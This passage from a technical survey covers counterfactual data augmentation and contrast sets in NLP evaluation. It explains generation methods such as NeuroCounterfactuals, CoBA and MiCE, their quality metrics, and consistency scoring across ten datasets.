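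Howard and colleagues gave up on small edits. Their method, NeuroCounterfactuals, starts from a sentence in a review and extracts the things it mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by matching them to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence containing those words. Among possible sentences *s*, it looks for the one that maximises

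P(*s* | *x*) − λ Σⱼ (1 − *Cⱼ*),

where *x* is the opening of the seed sentence, *Cⱼ* is 1 if the required word *j* appears and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is large. In one variant *x* is the first word of the seed, and in another it is the longest opening that sounds neutral.

For the Dreamcast review, the longer opening produced a new ending, "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox", which flips the label. But the constraint only requires words to appear, without preserving their meaning. The *Wuthering Heights* complaint uses "guts" as a noun, and one output used it as a verb, "the film guts its source material", in a sentence that the researchers judged positive. The method was also too slow for full reviews, so they applied it to single sentences.

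### Large language models as editors

A developer with a capable enough language model can ask it for edits and concentrate on filtering them. In *DISCO* (2023), a large language model proposes edits and a second model filters them.

In *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the language model edits a summary of the text instead of the text itself. The model first breaks a review into subject-predicate-object triples, so "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The method then finds the words that most influence the predictions of several classifiers, all trained on the original dataset. It treats a word as decisive for the label if it is among the most influential for a majority of the classifiers, and as spurious if it is for only a minority. The language model rewrites the triples that contain decisive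 words to fit a new label, leaves those with spurious words alone, and turns everything back into prose. The program also shuffles and drops some of the other triples and swaps gendered words, so the edits are deliberately not minimal.

Jin and colleagues chose voting because classifiers disagree about which words matter. By one measure of word importance, four classifiers all shared a top-five word in only 8.6% of IMDb cases, although at least two of them did in 81.4%. Voting removes the quirks of a single classifier, but not an artefact strong enough for all of them to learn, because they would all vote for it and the method would treat it as decisive.

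One published CoBA edit shows how much the text can change along with the label. The seed premise has a woman on a cellphone in front of the ocean, and the hypothesis is that she is telling her boyfriend about plans for the night. In the edit, a man sits by the ocean, and the hypothesis is that "a man" talking to his boyfriend is in a new car. The label changes from neutral to contradiction, but so do the gender, the place and the plans, so it's impossible to tell which change a model responded to. The human edit printed beside it is also flawed, with mismatched pronouns: "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors." Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't extensively evaluate how accurately the language model extracts triples or rebuilds text from them.

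### Four measures of quality

Researchers score generated edits on whether the new label is right, how small the change is, how natural the text sounds and how varied the edits are. For *n* edits *x*′₁ to *x*′ₙ with intended labels *y*′₁ to *y*′ₙ, two quantities describe the label:

label validity = (1/*n*) Σ 1[ *h*(*x*′ᵢ) = *y*′ᵢ ]

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[ *f*(*x*′ᵢ) = *y*′ᵢ ].

Here *h* is the label a careful reader would give, *f* is a classifier's prediction, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Validity is the measure that matters for counterfactual edits, but of the two, a program can compute only the flip rate.

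The other three measures in common use are

minimality = (words inserted, deleted or replaced) / (words in the seed example)

fluency = loss(*x*′) / loss(*x*)

distinct-*n* = (different *n*-word sequences) / (all *n*-word sequences).

Minimality is lower for smaller edits. Changing "The men riding together" to "The men are professionals" replaces two of four words, so the score is 0.5. The loss in the fluency ratio reflects how badly a language model predicts each word from the words around it, so a ratio near 1 means the edit sounds about as natural as the seed. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. Distinct-*n* falls when the edits reuse the same phrases.

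Howard and colleagues applied several of these measures to edits of film-review sentences. They also read 50 edits from each automatic method, without seeing the source or the intended label, and counted ungrammatical ones as failures. One of the methods, by Yang and colleagues (2021), deletes or replaces the words it identifies as causal and keeps the candidates closest to the original.

| Source of the edits | Edit distance | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Reached the intended label |
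|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Kaushik and colleagues) | 20 | 19.3 | 0.49 | not checked |
| Deletion or replacement (Yang and colleagues) | 8 | 29.1 | 0.56 | 24% |
| Antonyms (Wang and Culotta) | 13 | 65.6 | 0.58 | 28% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral opening | 48 | 12.7 | 0.45 | 46% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, first word only | 89 | 14.1 | 0.38 | 40% |
| The same without required words | 97 | 4.6 | 0.32 | not checked |

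A method can score well on any one of these measures and still produce poor edits. The antonym method has the highest diversity, probably in part because it produces unnatural word combinations such as "racism was best". The generator without required words has by far the best perplexity, but its output is closer to a new, rather predictable sentence than to an edit. Yang's method makes the smallest changes, but it leaves the label unchanged more often than the other methods do. Even the best of the four methods that Howard and colleagues checked missed the intended label more than half the time.

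Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with experts on 76 IMDb reviews from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. The experts changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%. The fluency ratios were 1.01 for the experts and 0.949 for MiCE. These results are similar, but MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that the experts had changed. By the estimate in the previous section, two crowd workers' edits to the same review overlap by roughly 41%. The comparison is loose because the datasets and calculations differ, but MiCE's edits seem to overlap with a person's somewhat less than a second person's would.

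### Why a classifier's flip rate can be circular

MiCE flipped the classifier's prediction for every IMDb review it edited. One was a warm review of a war film that praises its "outstanding acting" and ends with the score 7/10. MiCE changed only the score, to 4/10, and the prediction went from positive to negative, although the review still consists almost entirely of praise. Ross and colleagues found that, in very small edits, MiCE removed and inserted numerical ratings far more often than their frequency would predict.

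Ross and colleagues built MiCE to explain a classifier, and the edit does this by showing that the classifier may ignore a review's content when the review includes a score. But if someone mistakes the flip rate for a measure of label validity and adds the edit to a training set as a negative review, a model trained on it would learn to rely on the score more than the prose. Ross and colleagues warn that using MiCE's output this way could reinforce the artefacts it exposes.

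A mask-and-refill program can keep bad edits and discard good ones if it relies on a flawed classifier, such as the word-weight classifier from the first section, which weights genre words twice as heavily as opinion words. Given "A dull horror film. I left halfway", the program would blank "horror" first, because it picks words by gradient, and in a weighted sum each word's gradient is its weight. If the generator fills in "romantic", the sum turns positive and the program keeps the edit as a positive review, though the reviewer still left halfway. The proper edit, which makes the horror film gripping, still has a negative sum, so the program discards it.

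This problem can affect AutoCAD at two steps, because the same classifier selects the words and checks the result. As a safeguard, AutoCAD uses only seeds that the classifier labels correctly, on the assumption that the classifier is then more likely to have used the right words. This helps with some errors, but a classifier can label a seed correctly for a partly wrong reason, as the toy classifier does.

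Wen and colleagues compared the words their classifier selected with those humans had marked as explanations, and found a token-level F1 score of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also found that hiding the selected words during training reduced accuracy more than hiding other words did, even on test sets from other sources. Words that are predictive only because of artefacts in SNLI should matter less on those test sets, so the selected words probably include many causal ones. But the F1 score is low enough that many of the selected words may not be causal.

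A classifier used to check edits can also miss a real change. When Atanasova and colleagues removed necessary adverbial modifiers from the evidence, fact-checking models detected that information was missing only 21% of the time, compared with 63% for dates. A filter built from such models would reject most of the valid adverb edits and keep more of the date edits, which would skew the dataset towards changes that models already detect.

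Leaving generated edits unchecked is no better. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 80.5% on the original IMDb test sentences, 67.5% on the experts' contrast sets and 56.8% on NeuroCounterfactuals with a neutral opening. If the generated set's labels are as unreliable as those in the hand-checked sample, many of the classifier's "errors" on it are correct answers, and the set may not be the hardest of the three. Howard and colleagues conclude that generated edits can't reliably serve as test data unless people label them.

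### Validity against minimality

A larger edit can add more cues for the new label and leave fewer for the old one. Large edits are therefore more likely to be valid, but they provide less evidence about which feature mattered. Measuring this trade-off exactly requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked, and searching all possible texts for it is impractical.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this by using inputs with only two to four features. In one task, a language model read a description of a house (its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and predicted whether it cost more than $1.5 million. There were 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for every one. They then asked the model to change a house so that its own prediction would flip, and tested the changed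 house in a fresh conversation. Their measure of waste was

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*),

where *x*\* is the closest input that really does flip the prediction and *d* runs from 0 to 1 across the dataset. If the closest such house is 0.10 away and the model's edit moves 0.52, the excess is 0.42.

When the prompt said nothing about the size of the edit, all of the edits that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, made to house-price data flipped the prediction, but on average they were larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the average excess over the smallest edit that would work fell to 0.01, but only about 40% of the edits flipped the prediction. On a similar task about incomes, the average share of edits that flipped the prediction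 fell from 97.1% to 36.3% across the seven models tested. No model found the exact smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues checked several explanations for the failures. Difficulty measuring distance didn't explain them, since o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. An unstable boundary didn't either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed income edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Thirty reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model were more informative, because the model never tried to predict its own answer in them and often treated the boundary as belonging to some other system. Instructing it to predict itself step by step raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

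These results may not fully apply to generating counterfactual datasets. A model that writes edits for a dataset has to change the correct label, not its own prediction, so poor self-knowledge matters less. The inputs were also table rows put into words, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The effect of the prompt probably does carry over. A model asked only for a flip tends to change too much, while one asked for the smallest change tends to make edits too small to cause the flip. A developer can ask for several edits of different sizes and keep the smallest one that passes an outside check, much as MiCE does with its own classifier.

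### A checking procedure

A sound check needs judges whose errors differ from the generator's. A classifier trained on another dataset, a language model from a different developer or a human reader is a better judge than the classifier that chose the words. As with human edits, judges should not be shown the intended label or the source, and they should be able to answer "unclear".

Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of invalid edits. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of invalid edits get past all three, but if they all accept the same invalid edits, 30% do. Requiring agreement also discards valid edits. Three independent judges that each accept 90% of valid edits together accept 73%, and in a 2026 probing study a two-judge filter kept only half of the correct edits.

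People should then read a random sample of the edits the filter kept and a smaller sample of those it rejected, because the rejected edits show whether the filter is losing a particular kind of change. The readers can also mark whether anything changed that didn't need to, which a label check would miss. With 50 edits and an observed validity of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a sample of that size can't distinguish the 24% and 28% in the table above. With 400 edits, the margin is about 5 points.

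Planted errors measure the judges themselves. The developer mixes in some edits that people have confirmed as valid and some that are known to be wrong, and records the share of each that the judges accept. Call these shares *a* and *b*. If the judges accept a share *A* of the generated edits, then

validity before filtering = (*A* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

validity after filtering = *a* × (validity before filtering) / *A*.

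Suppose the judges accept 90% of the planted valid edits, 30% of the planted errors and 57.6% of the generated edits. Then 46% of the generated edits are valid. Keeping only the accepted edits raises that share to 72%, so more than a quarter of the filtered dataset would still have the wrong label.

The estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. A glowing review with a negative label is easy to catch, so such errors would make the estimate of *b* too low. Better planted errors copy the failures that generators produce, such as a complaint with one word swapped for its antonym, a review whose score changed but whose praise stayed, or a review that still calls the film dull but changes its genre from horror to romance.

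## Building a contrast set and scoring a model on it

Gardner and colleagues group the edited versions of each test example and give a model credit for a group only if it labels every text in it correctly. This is stricter than counting correct answers individually, the usual way to score a test set.

Their definitions start from the decision boundary, by which they mean all possible texts together with their correct labels. Around one test example *x*, the local decision boundary is the part that covers similar texts:

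*D*(*x*) = { (*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε }.

Here *y*′ is the correct label of *x*′, *d* measures the distance between two texts, and ε is a small limit. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from *D*(*x*), usually of texts whose label differs from that of *x*. If *ŷ*(*x*′) is the model's prediction, then

contrast consistency = (sets in which *ŷ*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every member) / (all sets).

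In their published scores, the original example counts as a member of its set.

One of their sets contains an IMDb review by a viewer who was "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and felt "quite sick" by the end. In the edited version the viewer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". Both versions keep the remark that the film got a bad review in the paper, so a model that relies on the word "bad" will get one of them wrong.

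Gardner and colleagues left *d* and ε unspecified and let experts judge what counts as a small change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that a formula could fully replace this judgment. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could use it to classify a new input by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, so constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task. A word count can limit the size of an edit, but someone still has to decide the label of the edited input.

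### From a list of phenomena to a set of edits

The procedure has five steps.

1. List the phenomena that the dataset should test, such as negation, counting or the order of events.
2. Draw seed examples from the test set.
3. Edit each seed according to the list. Keep the change small, so that any artefacts in the seed survive in the edit.
4. Tag each edit with its perturbation type.
5. Have a second person check the new labels.

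Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to build the contrast set before release. The creators know best which phenomena they intended to test, and after years of use, other researchers will already have drawn conclusions from the flawed scores. The edited examples should stay out of the training data, because a model could learn the editors' habits from them.

Editors should also not look at any model's answers while editing. An editor who sees which changes fool a particular model will start to favour edits that exploit its weaknesses, and the finished set will make that model look worse than one with different weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues do allow testing a model on a handful of edits beforehand, to find out which phenomena deserve the most time. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020), a rule-based method for generating NLI contrast sets, raises the same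 concern about test sets built with a model in the loop. By this standard, programs such as MiCE and AutoCAD are poor sources of test data, because they use a classifier to select which words to change.

DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, shows how the list of phenomena guides the editing. Its questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over Wikipedia passages about American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote them left several shortcuts. The most common answer to "How many…?" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The editors responded with three kinds of change:

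- They added reasoning steps to questions about censuses and wars, copying patterns that were already common in the football questions.
- They reversed part of a question's meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", or changed what it asked for, as from "How many countries" to "Which countries".
- They reordered events by changing the order in the question, the order in the passage or the dates themselves.

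Some of the reordering edits leave the answer unchanged. If a question asks which of two battles came first, naming them in the opposite order doesn't change the answer, but swapping their dates does. This is why the definition is that the labels usually change, not that they always do.

The parsing contrast set tests only how parsers attach prepositional phrases. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, and prepositional phrases are notoriously hard to parse because they can often modify either a noun or a verb. The "with" phrase modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it modifies "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The editor searched four collections of hand-parsed English sentences for ambiguous cases, changed a noun phrase next to the preposition to change the attachment, and then re-annotated the sentence.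 Only a small fraction of the sentences allowed such a change. Half of the 150 edits move the attachment from a verb to a noun, and half move it from a noun to a verb.

Because the edits have tags, a score can be broken down by phenomenon. On a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 on added reasoning steps, 53.2 on reversed meanings and 47.3 on reordered events. It did best on the added steps, so they don't seem to make the test unfairly hard. On MATRES, a dataset about whether one event happened before another, the model got 66.5% right when the edit changed the order of mention and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction such as "once" or "before". Chance alone could produce gaps of this size, because only 25 of the DROP edits reorder events and about 96 of the MATRES edits change a conjunction. The samples are therefore too small to support Gardner and colleagues' reading of such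 differences as strengths and weaknesses of the models.

### Adversarial examples and invariance tests

People often confuse contrast sets with adversarial examples, which Gardner and colleagues describe as almost their methodological opposite. An attacker who constructs an ordinary adversarial example looks for a small change that alters the model's prediction while the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call this a sensitivity adversarial example. They also define the reverse case, an invariance adversarial example, in which a small change alters the correct label and the prediction stays the same. If *f* is the model and *O* gives the correct label, the two kinds of failure on a correctly classified input *x* are

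sensitivity: *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x*\*) = *O*(*x*)

invariance: *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

A model fails in the second way when it labels a seed correctly and then gives the same label to its label-changing edit. But an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, so the results describe the model's worst case. The editors of a contrast set write their edits without knowing which ones the model will get right.

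Making a model ignore small changes to its input can also make it miss changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier for handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep its correct prediction under any change within a certain distance. But a change within that distance could turn a 3 into a 5. The classifier agreed with human labels on 60% of the images altered in this way by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

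Label-preserving edits can also show that a model is not sensitive enough to meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) added to each passage a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. The average score of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36, because the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only resembles it.

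*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes invariance tests, which use edits that should not change the prediction. Replacing place names in tweets about airlines changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model 20.8% of the time. CheckList also includes directional tests, which use edits that should move the prediction in a known direction. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the model's prediction more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases.

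Both tests compare predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled text and are easy to run at scale. A contrast set needs a correct label for every text, but it can detect a model that gives the same answer to everything. Such a model passes every invariance test because its prediction never changes, but it fails every contrast set whose members have different labels.

### Results on ten datasets

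Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. They used each set to score a model that was at or near the best available in 2020, usually a fine-tuned version of BERT, RoBERTa or a similar language model.

| Dataset and task | Edits | Sets | Original test | Edits only | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: whether a sentence is true of two photos | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
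| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: attachment of prepositional phrases | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: whether an argument is for or against a claim | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: numerical reasoning about a passage | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: whom or what an expression refers to | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
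| ROPES: applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. For DROP and Quoref, the two accuracy columns show F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. An answer in these two datasets counts towards consistency if its F1 is above 0.8.

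Every model did worse on the edits, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The parsing result is the most surprising, because the same type of parser attaches 95.7% of words correctly on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark. Even on the unedited sentences, the parser scored 64.7%, well below its 79.0% on prepositions in general, so the editor had selected hard cases.

Later models have done better on some of these contrast sets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) found large gains in consistency on four of them with the language model Flan-T5-11B, but not on BoolQ or DROP. A gap between accuracy and consistency persists in newer models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 had 98.9% accuracy on the base questions but 86.6% consistency across families of reformulated ones.

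A model might also do worse on the edits because they are harder or have wrong labels. To test this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original examples and their edits from each of four datasets, and nobody answered edits they had written.

| Human score | Original | Edited | Model's drop on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 4.6 |
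| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 15.2 |

This makes it very unlikely that harder edits explain the model's drop on IMDb. They remain a possible explanation for Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points, almost half as much as the model. With about 100 examples, a difference of that size could be chance, or some of the Quoref edits could be harder. The check also doesn't cover DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, where the models' scores fell most.

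Most edits took one to three minutes, but the parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each. Including validation, the team spent about 16 hours on 947 DROP edits (about one minute each) and about 70 hours on 588 film reviews (about seven minutes each). Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers took about five minutes to edit a review, not counting validation, so experts seem to lose their speed advantage on long texts.

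### What accuracy implies about consistency

Suppose a task has two labels, and each contrast set consists of a seed and one label-changing edit. A classifier that ignores the edited words gives both texts the same label. It gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on individual texts and 0% on consistency. A classifier that guesses at random also scores 50% on individual texts, but 25% on consistency.

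More generally, let *a* be the accuracy on the seeds, *b* the accuracy on the edits and *c* the consistency. A consistent pair needs both answers to be right, so *c* can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. A pair fails only if it contains at least one wrong answer, so the share of failed pairs is at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*). Therefore

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ *c* ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

The same three numbers also show how the pairs fail:

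exactly one answer right = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

both answers wrong = 1 − *a* − *b* + *c*.

With two labels, a pair with exactly one right answer is a pair to which the model gave the same label twice.

These formulas require *a* and *b* to come from the same pairs. They do for parsing, because Gardner and colleagues report the 64.7% for the unedited versions of the same 150 sentences. The parser therefore got both versions right in 26 pairs, only the original right in 71, only the edit right in 43 and both wrong in 10. It was right about exactly one version in 114 of the 150 pairs, or 76%. Since each preposition has only two reasonable attachments, the parser must usually have chosen the same one both times. Gardner and colleagues suspect that it relies on the words around the preposition, so that in "demanded talks with" it tends to attach "with" to the same word whatever follows.

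The IMDb figures support the same conclusion but need more cautious reading. If all three scores described the same 488 pairs, consistency could not be lower than 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, but the reported figure is 77.8%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so one of the scores probably comes from other texts or another run. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, faced the same uncertainty with other datasets in the table and assumed that accuracy on the full test set was close to accuracy on the seeds.

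On reviews, as in parsing, the model failed mainly because its prediction did not change when the text did. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact accuracy on the seeds. If that accuracy was about 93.6%, the model gave both texts the same label in every failed pair. If it was 90%, the model gave both texts the same label in 18.6% of all pairs and got both wrong in 3.6%, so 84% of the failures would still be pairs with a repeated label.

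Johnson and Marasović use these limits to ask whether a model is more consistent than its accuracy would lead us to expect. For *n* pairs and *A* correct answers in total, they count the ways in which those answers could be spread over the texts. If every arrangement is equally likely, the probability of exactly *C* consistent pairs is

P(*C* | *A*) = (*n* choose *C*) × (*n* − *C* choose *A* − 2*C*) × 2^(*A* − 2*C*) / (2*n* choose *A*).

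The numerator counts the ways to choose the consistent pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, and then the right answer in each of those. A model's relative consistency is the probability of getting its number of consistent pairs or fewer by chance. On 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has 37.1%. The second model is the better one to use, but its right answers form complete pairs less often than expected by chance.

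For the parser, relative consistency is near zero. Random placement would give it about 46 consistent pairs, and it had 26. For PERSPECTRUM, relative consistency is 97.6%, but the model had only 171 consistent pairs against an expected 168. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their formula treats all texts as equally difficult. In real data, a model is likely to get both answers wrong on an obscure passage and both right on an easy one. This raises consistency without any special skill, so a very low value is more informative than a high one.

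### Larger sets and small samples

Consistency falls as sets grow, even if the model stays the same. If a model gets each text right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it will be consistent on 64% of sets with two texts, 51% of sets with three and 33% of sets with five. Johnson and Marasović also derive limits for larger sets. Since one wrong answer can make only one set inconsistent, a model with accuracy α on sets of *k* texts has a consistency of at least 1 − *k*(1 − α) and at most α. At 80% accuracy, consistency can range from 60% to 80% for pairs and from 0% to 80% for sets of five.

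Set size affects comparisons between datasets in the table. The models for NLVR2 and MATRES have similar accuracy on the edits (61.1% and 63.3%), but their consistency differs more (30.1% and 40.6%). NLVR2 has an average of 2.1 edits per set, and MATRES has 1.7. If errors were independent, the accuracies and set sizes alone would predict consistency of about 27% and 34%, which would account for more than half of the gap. A fairer comparison can use one randomly chosen edit from each set and score only the pair it forms with the original.

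Wrong labels also lower consistency scores more when sets are larger, because a perfect model fails any set that contains one. If 5% of edits are mislabeled, a perfect model can be consistent on 95% of sets with one edit each, but on only 77% of sets with five.

The number of sets also determines how precise the score is. BoolQ has 339 edits but only 70 sets, so its consistency of 59.0% has a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41 / 70), or 5.9 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 47% to 71%. Writing more edits per seed would not narrow that interval. The editors would need about 370 sets to narrow it to 5 points either side. The model's errors on BoolQ are also concentrated in a minority of sets. It got about 98 edits wrong but failed only about 29 sets, so each failed set contains more than three wrong answers on average.

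### Later contrast sets and automatic construction

In *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used explicit thresholds instead of expert judgement to decide whether an edited question was close enough to the original. Their questions come without a passage, so an editor has to know the facts to be sure that the new question has an answer. The language model InstructGPT drafted most of the edits, and the rest came from an existing dataset of ambiguous questions. The team kept an edit only if it changed at most three words and its similarity to the original, computed by a sentence-embedding model, was at least 0.95 out of 1. They also dropped drafts that merely added a word such as "first", "last" or "not", because these usually had no answer. Crowd workers then judged and answered most of the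 machine-written questions.

This produced 3,343 edited questions. One changes "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" to "Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem?" The tested system first retrieves Wikipedia passages and then extracts an answer from them. It answered 63% of its training questions correctly, 43% of the standard test questions and 20% to 25% of the edited ones. About 70% of the passages it retrieved for an edited question were the same as for the original, which suggests that it often failed at the retrieval step. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, the team edited training questions, which the system had already seen, so the fair baseline is 43% rather than 63%. Some of the remaining drop may also occur because the edited questions are harder. For example, fewer texts discuss the second-highest scorer in a basketball game than the highest.

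Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could move examples across the decision boundary without already being able to do the task. Later projects still used programs to make the edits, and some checked the results more thoroughly than others. For *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), a program broke reading-comprehension questions into steps and then edited the questions, and crowd workers marked which results were valid. The valid edits contained a different mix of perturbation types from the full set, so the team also scored models on a random sample with the same mix as the valid edits. This helped them tell whether a change in score came from better labels or from easier kinds of edit. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote SNLI hypotheses to produce 3,000 edits, and people read only 10% of them.

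The term "contrast set" is also used for other kinds of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) used a program to replace words in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms, which is an invariance test in the terms used here. A small ELECTRA model's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. The manual review covered grammar and coherence, so part of that drop may come from "synonyms" that changed the correct label.

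Later benchmarks have reused the original sets under different rules. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, includes the IMDb and BoolQ sets but keeps only edits that change the answer, which excludes some of the BoolQ edits. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a test suite based on the EU's AI Act, gives the model the original BoolQ question and its correct answer, then asks the edited question. The correct answer to the edited question is always the opposite of the one given, so a model could score 100% by reversing that answer without reading the passage.

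## What success and failure on edited examples show

When a model labels a seed example correctly but its edited version incorrectly, its rule for the task is wrong for some inputs similar to that example. The error alone doesn't show which part of the text caused it. The NLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues help narrow down the cause because workers edited the premise and the hypothesis separately. Each edited pair shares one unchanged sentence with its seed, so a model that relies only on that sentence will give both pairs the same label.

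### Changing the premise under a fixed hypothesis

The group fine-tuned BERT on different mixtures of original and edited pairs. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of test pair.

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | New premise | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
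| 3,300 pairs with a new premise | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 edited pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

With 500,000 training pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on the original examples but 54.3% on new premises. More data of the same kind raised both scores but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 32.5 points with 1,670 training pairs and 36.1 with 500,000.

The group also trained a smaller network on SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on new premises, far below the 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. To do that much worse than guessing, a model needs a cue that points to wrong answers, and the unchanged hypothesis is such a cue. The network can't see that the premise has changed, so it gives the same answer as before. If that answer was right for the seed, it is wrong for both premise edits, because they have the other two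 labels. If it was wrong for the seed, it is right for exactly one of them. A network with accuracy *a* on the seeds should therefore score

(1 − *a*) / 2

on the edits, which is 15.5% when *a* is 69.0%. A version trained on 8,300 hypotheses scored 60.2% on the originals, so the formula predicts 19.9%, and its actual score was 20.5%.

A model that never sees the premise always gets one of three labels right across a seed and its two premise edits, whatever cues it has learned. The drop to 15.4% is therefore little evidence about this particular network, but it gives a reference point for BERT. At 54.3%, BERT was about halfway between such a model and one whose accuracy doesn't fall when the premise changes. BERT clearly used the premise, but not well enough to keep its accuracy on the edited examples.

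The hypothesis-only network scored 53.2% on new hypotheses, well above guessing, so the workers who wrote them must have repeated some habits of the original SNLI workers. This may explain why BERT lost only 16 points on them. If an editor uses "no" to create a contradiction, for example, a model that associates "no" with contradiction will get the edit right. A team that edited only the hypotheses would have seen less than half of BERT's drop.

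### How a word loses its weight

In film reviews, the editors mostly left words such as "romantic" and "horror" alone. Suppose that 70 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. Once the editors flip every label, 70 of the edited versions are positive, so "horror" predicts a positive label in the edited set. In the combined set, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer helps predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues found this pattern with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that weights individual words. Genre words were among its strongest features when it trained on either set alone, but lost their predictive value when it trained on both. The same happened to less obvious words, including "my" and "will" on the positive side and "script" and "minutes" on the negative side.

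The reversal helps to explain why the SVM did poorly on whichever kind of review it wasn't trained on. Trained on 1,707 original reviews, it scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on edits. Trained on the edits, it scored 91.2% on edits and 58.3% on originals. Trained on both, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits. When BERT was trained on originals, its score dropped much less, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edits. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT did better because it was pre-trained on a larger collection, where the same patterns may not have held.

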